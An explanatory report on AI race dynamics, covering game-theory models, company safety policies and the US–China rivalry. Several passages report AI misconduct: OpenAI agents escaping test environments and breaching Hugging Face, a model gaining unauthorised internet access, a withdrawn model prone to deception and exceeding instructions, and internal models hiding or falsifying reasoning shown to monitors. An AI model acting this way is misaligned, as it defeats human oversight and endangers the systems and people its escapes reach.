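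In the worked example with L at 20, both developers would slow down if each trusted the other. But if one of them believes every risk is half as large as it really is, racing alone seems to be worth 0.875 × 10 − 0.125 × 20 = 6.25, compared with about 4.4 if both go slowly. Racing also seems better if the rival races, so this developer races either way. The other developer judges the risks correctly, but its best response to a racing rival is to race too. Each ends up with a true expected payoff of −3.75, when each could have had 3.75 if both had gone slowly.

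If L is 35, slowing down is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a developer with accurate estimates goes slowly. The optimist still races, because racing looks better at any L below 38.75 to someone who thinks the risks are half their true size. This raises the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 25 percent, although the true payoffs give neither developer a reason to race.

Two developers who both take the danger seriously can still end up racing, because neither knows what the other believes. With L at 20, a developer should race if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be an optimist. More competitors make the problem worse. If each of five companies has an independent 20 percent chance of badly underestimating the danger, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one does.

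*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models such mistrust. In the model, stopping is permanent, and each company would stop if it knew that its rival would too. But each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, such as one that sees no danger. With the numbers used for one of the paper's charts, the companies always race until disaster strikes if they think the chance that a rival is able to stop is below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop at once or race to the end. Above 17 percent, a race to the end is no longer a stable outcome, and it becomes less likely as trust grows.

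Those thresholds are low because the example assumes an extremely dangerous technology. If the danger were 40 percent lower, a race to the end would remain possible until trust reached about 38 percent. Faster news about a rival can also backfire when trust is moderate, because each company is then tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop.

Rivals can also agree that the danger is large but disagree about who would cause it. In Grace's picture of a crowd on thin ice, the person about to sprint thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". This belief gives a country an extra motive to go first, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". It equals D times the difference between the chance a country gives its own system of being safe and the chance it gives its rival's. If each country in the earlier example thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only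 70 percent, the premium is 100 × 0.1 = 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so each would be willing to go first even if the prize were worth nothing.

Here the disaster does affect a country's decision, but it encourages the country to race. The worse a country thinks the disaster would be, the more it wants to develop advanced AI before a rival it considers less careful. Tan sees this reasoning in Musk's decision to found xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and in Amodei's argument that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Two rivals cannot each be safer than the other, so if both reason this way, at least one is adding to the danger it means to reduce.

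## How competition shapes safety decisions inside AI companies

In the race models, each team sets a single safety level, but a real company makes many smaller choices, such as how long to test an AI model, when to release it, how much computing power to spend monitoring it, and what its safety policy requires.

A company without rivals also wants to sell its product soon, so a rushed choice doesn't by itself show that competition was the cause. But rivals make waiting more expensive. Suppose a new model will earn $2 billion a month for a year. If nobody else sells anything like it, another month of testing only delays the income by a month, which costs about $200 million at an annual interest rate of 10 percent. If a rival releases a similar model during that month and takes a quarter of the customers for the year, the company loses another $6 billion, which makes the delay about thirty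 times as expensive.

### Investors, rivals and recruits

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, former US Treasury official Connor Martin argues that the market pushes the companies to keep going even if they sincerely want to slow down. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei and other company heads called for a slowdown. Despite this pressure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay his company's share offering.

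Martin thinks that each company sees itself in a prisoner's dilemma and won't slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI similarly argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, only days before, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

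AI companies can lose employees by moving too fast as well as by moving too slowly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI, and every company in the race needs people with his skills.

### Less time for tests, more computing power for monitoring

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangers. Testers got six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. Eight people familiar with the process said the tests had become less thorough, and the newspaper linked this to pressure to stay ahead of competitors.

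That same month, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, gave a different reason for changing how the company tests its models. Making better models now took less additional training, so OpenAI could release them more often, and its tests had to keep up. Every frontier model would go through automated tests. Slower work, such as having experts try to misuse a model or running studies in a biology laboratory, would follow if the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, asked for it. Automation can save time with little added risk when the danger is well understood, but it is less likely to catch a problem that nobody has thought to write a test for.

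There is good evidence that testing got shorter, but competition is only one possible cause. The cause of the reported rush to finish tests before the Hugging Face breach is also unclear, because nobody has shown whether a rival, investors or the company's own plans determined the release date.

By contrast, OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the breach, which took about 20 percent more computing power, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If a company has a fixed number of chips, an overhead of that size lengthens a ten-week training run to twelve weeks. This is the trade-off in Armstrong's race, where every gain in safety reduces speed. OpenAI also told reporters that it would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, so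 it will probably have to accept lower profits as well.

### Policies that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. One sign of Critical self-improvement would be a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

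A clause headed "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to lower its requirements for a type of danger if another developer releases a system that is High or Critical in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI says it included this last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

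The reasoning behind the clause is easiest to defend for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company prevents less harm by making its own model refuse. The reasoning is weaker for models that act against their developers' intentions, because one company's escaped agents do not make another's any less dangerous.

The clause could also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose five companies have safeguards that score 90 out of 100, and a sixth releases a model with safeguards that score 40. If all five have a clause like OpenAI's, each could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the sixth. The rule against meaningfully increasing the overall risk should stop them, but each company judges only its own contribution. If each company raises the risk by one percentage point, it might consider its own increase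 negligible, even though the five together add five points.

The clause is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, because OpenAI names a rival's behaviour as a reason to change its own requirements. It allows OpenAI to lower safeguards, but does not prove that the company has lowered any.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, for reasons that had more to do with its own models than with competition. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Rewriting a limit just as a model approaches it could be a way to loosen it without saying so, although OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

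Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, interviewed Sabina Nong, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute who had compared versions of the policy. According to Nong, Anthropic used to promise that it would pause on its own if its models crossed certain thresholds, but under the version in force in July 2026 it would only consider pausing if its competitors did the same. Nong also said that OpenAI had attached similar conditions, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their pledges to pause altogether. Her institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it isn't neutral, but the policies are public and anyone can check her account against them.

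Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This is a much weaker commitment than a threshold in a policy, because outsiders can't tell what would change his mind.

A conditional promise can work, as it did in simulations by Han and colleagues, but in that case both sides had signed the pledge. If Anthropic and OpenAI are each waiting for the other to pause first, neither will pause, even if both are sincere. A company can avoid this deadlock by promising to pause regardless of what the other does, but it may lose the race if it keeps that promise.

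### How outside experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to use reputation to counter commercial pressure by making companies' safety practices easy to compare. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public documents, test results and companies' survey answers from no later than 3 June, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Each final grade averages the experts' judgements on a scale from A (4.0) to F (0).

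Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai came next, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C− on existential safety, which includes companies' plans for keeping very capable AI under human control.

In summer 2025 the best three grades were C+, C and C−, so the leaders had hardly improved in a year when their models advanced a great deal. The comparison is rough because the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies that year and used a different set of indicators.

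The experts accused companies of "moving the goalposts" by weakening their safety pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They were also unimpressed by companies' calls for a coordinated pause, which didn't specify what would trigger it or who would adjudicate, and which no company was willing to start. But the grades were based largely on public material, so they may reflect how well a company documents its safety work more than how well it does the work, and a careful company that published little would also score badly.

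The Index also cannot show that competition lowered the grades, because all nine companies have competitors. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan he did not know whether the top three did well because they were American or because they were the richest and most experienced. If money is the reason, the result fits the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which extra resources can make AI safer.

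### When OpenAI held back

Between July and October 2026 OpenAI delayed a release or stopped work at least four times:

| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Until 9 July | Limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" | The US government wanted to assess it |
| August | Paused some frontier training | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
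| 28 September | Cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

The first delay had little to do with OpenAI's own caution. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #77* that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models as well. In August, by contrast, OpenAI paused training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

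The best-documented decision is OpenAI's choice to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it could have sold. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model was more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Persistence makes a model more useful to customers, but it may also make the model try harder to get round restrictions.

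The decision is good evidence that competition does not always override safety. It is less clear how much OpenAI lost. GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks earlier, so the company still had a new flagship to sell, and by mid-November it also had GPT-6.2 Astra. The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI says that pausing hurt it competitively, but a year's pause would be a far harder test.

OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. It announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were to meet President Trump. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments. Fear of courts and bad publicity can restrain a company even when its rivals are speeding up. These cases therefore show that other pressures can outweigh competition, but they don't isolate its effect.

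OpenAI says its new rules are slowing releases more generally. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and another before the public can. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, has teams of models try to break out of the test environment, and says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. The most capable research models also stop producing output if the control system becomes unavailable.

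Jackson credits OpenAI for cancelling the release, but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. When the decision is left to the company, it can also choose to release the model.

A company's response to proposed binding rules can help distinguish fear of rivals from reluctance to take on the burden of safety measures. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, says OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios. If so, fear of American rivals can't fully explain its position, because an audit law would apply to them too. OpenAI might still have objected to the details of the bills or worried about competitors abroad.

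### The race to the top

Competition can also reward caution, and Amodei says he helped found Anthropic partly on that idea. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and its analyses of the risks so that society can oversee the technology better. Its responsible practices also attract talented people, which encourages rivals to match those practices. He stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

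Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many of them came because of some responsible practice. When one accepts an offer, he asks the person to tell the companies they turned down what the practice was. After a few people have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

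This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for researchers. But he doesn't name a practice or count the cases, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. There is firmer evidence in the footnotes of the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy and credits Meta's framework for some of its criteria. So companies do borrow safety practices from each other. They can also borrow loopholes, and if Nong is right, more than one company now puts conditions on pausing in its policy.

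Amodei concedes that the strategy has a tension. The leading company can do the most to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose Anthropic's example lowers the industry's chance of causing a disaster from 10 percent to 8, but its competition brings dangerous models a year sooner. Anthropic has made the world less safe if safety researchers could have used that year to lower the risk by three percentage points, but safer if they could have lowered it by only one. Amodei believes the company's record validates the strategy, but nobody can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic.

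In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract, Krishan reports. The refusal shows that the company was willing to lose revenue over how customers use its models. It is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would give up its position among the leading AI developers.

### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training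 new models. Employees also fear that executives will put profits before safety.

The models are also getting harder to monitor. Developers have relied on models to write out their reasoning, so that a person or another program can spot a dangerous plan. According to Mills, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face breach partly by expanding this kind of monitoring, so if the accounts are accurate, its extra spending may buy less safety than it appears to.

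The sources are anonymous, and nobody has counted how many employees share their doubts. Their accounts also don't show that competition made the models hard to control. A company with no rivals would face the same technical problem, though it could spend longer on it.

One proposal is to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only internally. This would keep them away from criminals, and a company with no release date to meet might test more patiently. But it would not prevent accidents like the Hugging Face breach, because the main model behind that breach was already internal. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company added that it might slow down even if doing so hurt the company, and said it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security.

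Internal use would also leave most of the rewards for racing in place. A company can use its best model to develop the next one, and it can sell products and scientific results without giving anyone direct access to the model. It can also win prestige, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

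If AI companies stopped releasing models, outsiders would know less about how fast each company was moving. Independent testers and competitors can measure what a released model can do. Without releases, a rival could not tell whether a company had slowed down or was keeping its progress to itself, unless someone with inside access, such as an embedded evaluator, could tell them. In a stag hunt, that doubt can be enough to keep both companies racing.

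## How rivalry between the United States and China affects slowing down

The US government could order all American AI companies to slow down together, but it could not give the same order to Chinese companies, and no authority has power over both countries. Opponents of a slowdown therefore argue that it would only hand America's lead to a less careful rival.

### The case against slowing first

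After Amodei and other company heads called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied on social media that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The investor Marc Andreessen had earlier called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI, in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

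This argument can fail for several reasons. China might not be trying to build superintelligence, might be too far behind to profit from an American delay, or might slow down if America did. A Chinese lead might also do less harm than a rushed American project. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the argument assumes the winner gets a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Without that advantage, the country that comes second can still catch up.

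Amodei accepts much of the argument but still wants to slow down. In his November essay, he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and this is one of his reasons for rejecting a complete stop. He wants democratic countries to set a pace among themselves and seek safety agreements with China, while continuing to deny China the best chips. He expects this to leave the American lead intact.

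In a related proposal in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted America to race ahead and then "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra time on alignment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss his plan in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. If America must stay ahead and China will not slow down, the size of America's lead limits how much extra time it can take.

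### How far ahead America is

On 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He based this estimate on general test scores. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so the size of the gap depends on the skill being measured.

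Both figures compare downloadable models with closed ones, and neither includes models that companies keep to themselves. Suppose American companies hold a new model back for four months before releasing it, and Chinese companies hold theirs back for one. If a Chinese model released today matches an American one released three months ago, the American company finished its model seven months ago and the Chinese company finished its model one month ago. The real gap is then six months, although the releases were only three months apart.

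By the same arithmetic, more cautious releases would make America appear to lose ground even if its research lead were unchanged. *America First* speculates that American companies could agree to release new capabilities more slowly and still keep their lead, because internal progress need not slow by as much. But slower releases would do little to prevent accidents during testing, like the Hugging Face breach.

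*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the lead that matters is in computing power, of which America has about nine times as much as China. According to an analysis cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the gap in chips is even wider, with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei expected to reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The two estimates are compatible because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled or rented in foreign data centres.

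More computing power allows more experiments at once, but it doesn't speed up research in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast.

China could quickly erase much of the American lead by stealing a model. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level scale of computer security whose top level can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of hurried repairs would not get them to level five. Parrack therefore counts better security among the benefits of slowing down. If a company spends three months protecting a model that China would otherwise have stolen, the delay may preserve more of the lead than it loses.

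### How much time the lead can buy

Suppose the United States is six months ahead, both countries normally advance at the same speed, and China does not slow down. The table shows what happens if the United States slows until China catches up.

| American speed | Time until China catches up | American progress in that time | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | None | 6 months |
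| Half | 12 months | 6 months' worth | 6 months |
| Three quarters | 24 months | 18 months' worth | 6 months |

America gains six months by slowing down, the same as its lead, however it spreads out the slowdown. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so on these assumptions America could not get that much time on its own without falling behind.

The calculation changes if America is normally faster than China. At Parrack's figure of 1.9 times China's speed, America could slow to China's pace without losing any of its lead. A year's work would then take almost 23 months, which adds nearly the extra year that Amodei wants. This is the main reason Parrack thinks America has room to slow down.

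But if American companies really are doing research nearly twice as fast, their lead should be growing quickly, yet Parrack still describes it as a few months. One possible explanation is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. Chinese companies that rely heavily on distillation would slow down too if American companies released fewer advances. *America First* asks how much of each foreign release derives from public American models. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether China would overtake a slower America or slow down for lack of new models to copy.

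Pacing may also slow companies less than it appears to. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back weeks or months, and that a steadier pace might have prevented some of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules that campaigners propose would slow American companies by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. A 2 percent loss would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to 9.8-fold. This is a good answer to people who oppose safety tests because of China, but it does not apply to a year-long slowdown.

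### What China is trying to do

China's AI plans of 2017 and 2025 are ambitious, but neither describes a race to superintelligence. The goal of the 2017 national plan was to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The 2025 plan, "AI Plus", concentrates on getting factories, hospitals and public services to use the technology.

American policy documents describe AI development as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

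Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* that the race is largely a Western story, and that the idea of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He finds no support for that idea in China's public statements or in what outsiders can see of its investment. *Against racing to AGI* adds that governments have put relatively little money into the most advanced systems, that researchers still move between countries, and that companies give many leading models away. In an all-out race, governments would probably spend more, restrict researchers' movement, and stop companies from giving those models away.

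According to the Transformer article, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, American technology companies cited China when asking for lighter regulation, military partnerships and export controls, which they stood to gain from. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier arms races, in which groups with inside knowledge and something to sell exaggerated foreign threats.

The American companies' motives make their warnings less trustworthy, but those motives aren't evidence about China's plans. A secret programme would leave few public traces, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public. They also cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were beginning to discuss superintelligence. A Chinese company whose models trail the best public ones by three months is clearly trying to build very capable AI, whatever the government intends.

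China's behaviour over chips is also ambiguous. In May 2026 Trump said that China had not approved purchases of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips because "they want to develop their own", according to an account published by Fudan University. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would probably have taken the chips, but a government preparing for a long contest might refuse them so that its own manufacturers had customers.

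### Whether racing provokes racing

If the United States races to build AGI because it wrongly believes China is racing, it could cause China to start. *Against racing to AGI* argues that an American sprint would suggest to Chinese leaders that they must sprint too or be dominated. The paper adds that it could also convince them that mutual restraint is impossible, even if the United States would have accepted it.

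One country's racing plausibly provokes the other to race, and the missile race that followed Khrushchev's boasts started in much this way. But nobody has measured how strong this effect is, and China might respond to an American slowdown by trying to overtake the United States.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race between the United States and China: the United States could lose, either country could start a war to avoid losing, and people could lose control of the AI that the winner builds.

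Fear of a rival's AI could lead to war even if the fear were mistaken. Some analysts worry that very advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving that enemy unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent even a superintelligence from doing this. But a government that merely suspected its missiles were vulnerable might fire them in a crisis before they could be destroyed. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might think it is stronger. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the United States and China already risk fighting over.

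Rendall and colleagues also think Aschenbrenner's plan assumes too much. The United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking an attack, then either persuade China to accept a safety agreement or overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. When the time came, it would also have to use its lead to work on safety, but a president who sees the lead itself as the goal may prefer to keep it.

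### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Suppose that slowing down lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to 10 percent, but raises the chance that China takes the lead from 10 percent to 40 percent. Because the second change is 30 percentage points and the first is only five, slowing down is worthwhile for the United States only if a catastrophe is more than six times as bad as a Chinese lead. Someone who expects a Chinese lead to mean permanent worldwide tyranny might refuse to slow down, while someone who expects it to mean lost exports would readily agree.

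Amodei fears the first outcome, and Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies must lead because the leader can shape the rules for AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military domination, he argues, because that also depends on factories, energy, allies and money. And if AI becomes powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that America will still control it.

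Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* replies that authoritarian rule is an internal matter and does not by itself make a country a threat abroad. That is logically true, but a government without elections or a free press also has fewer people to restrain it abroad. Rendall and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

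The argument also assumes that China would be less careful. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety grades, the Chinese companies ranked below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but so did the American companies Meta and xAI. The grades are based largely on published documents, so they can't establish how a Chinese project would handle a dangerous model.

If a less careful China built superintelligence first, America could suffer both domination and a loss of control. This is the strongest reason to worry about who leads, but fear of that outcome can also make officials reckless. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a risk above 10 percent of losing control of AI if the alternative was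 to fall behind.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence instead of a race. Each country would make clear that it will disable any foreign project that comes close to superintelligence. It would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Because no country could expect to finish such a project, racing would gain it little. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war.

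A country that slows down has less to fear from a cheating rival if it can stop the rival's project before it succeeds. This appeals to supporters of a slowdown because it does not require the countries to trust each other.

*Against racing to AGI* takes the idea seriously but argues that it is unstable. AI companies are likely to improve their defences, partly by using AI to fix security flaws. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Either country might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was secretly training a dangerous model there.

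Deterrence also works only if each side believes the other will act. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would risk nuclear war over activity that looks harmless, especially if its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely once a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat would then become more convincing as the time leaders had to negotiate and decide shrank to only days.

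Even a successful threat would become less effective as algorithms and chips improve. Developers would need less hardware for the same result, and eventually a dangerous project might not need a data centre large enough for an enemy to find. Countries might also train AI systems to fight rivals and seize advantages, which are bad tendencies to build into a technology that people hope to control. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether deterrence would be more dangerous than a race, because a race could also end in war.

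### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By slowing Chinese AI development, these controls can let the United States slow its own development for longer without losing its lead. For example, if the controls halve China's speed, a lead that would have lasted six months during an American pause would last twelve months instead.

Tarun Chhabra, a former White House technology official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that critics of chip export controls should ask where China would be without them. China already has the engineers and the energy, so the race would be much tighter if it had the chips too. This is a fair reply to people who treat every good Chinese model as proof that the controls have failed. But the argument depends on what would have happened without the controls, which nobody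 can observe, and smuggling and foreign data centres weaken the controls in practice.

The American government has also repeatedly loosened its chip export rules, for example by allowing sales of the H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that America has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

Controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says many American policymakers came to see AI as a contest that only one side can win. Chinese leaders who conclude that America wants to hold their country back for good may see a proposed slowdown as another way to do that. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Washington tightened its chip restrictions again just before the two presidents met in November.

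Amodei wants to keep the controls while negotiating. They would give America a fallback if the talks failed and a concession to offer if they went well. But if China expects the controls to stay whatever it signs, it has less reason to sign. America could promise to relax them in return for a slowdown it could verify, but every chip it then sold to China would reduce its ability to slow down alone if the deal collapsed.

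### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American government. Unofficial talks continued, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits mutual interest, rather than mutual trust, for sustaining Brookings' own series of talks with Chinese experts.

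Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official talks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without them. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

At their Washington summit in September, the presidents set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one says "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one says "AI". Trump prefers that name for the technology as a whole, so the American wording does not limit the talks to systems smarter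 than people.

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If escaped American agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the American government. American officials could call promptly to explain what had happened, which could help both sides shut the agents down. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Officials would also have to know about an incident before they could call, and OpenAI's staff took several days to notice the one involving Hugging Face.

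An older essay in China-US Focus expresses doubt about such a hotline because earlier crisis channels between the two countries have worked badly. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings on a narrow set of risks, modelled on an existing agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. Officials who already know each other and have agreed on what counts as an incident are more likely to answer a hotline call.

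None of these agreements calls for either country to slow down. At the September summit Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, BigGo Finance reports. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that America opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may be sincere, but China is behind and would have reason to make this appeal either way, since a common limit would restrain the leader most. America could test his sincerity by offering a specific limit on both countries.

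## Whether warnings lead to action

By autumn 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI was moving too fast, and the heads of the leading AI companies had publicly agreed. Their concern has not yet led to a binding limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. This is a reason to doubt that awareness of the danger is enough to change the world's course, as people imply when they say it is sleepwalking into disaster.

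### What the public thinks

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. In a YouGov poll reported by the technology site TechRadar, 71 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 51 percent said it was developing faster than they had expected.

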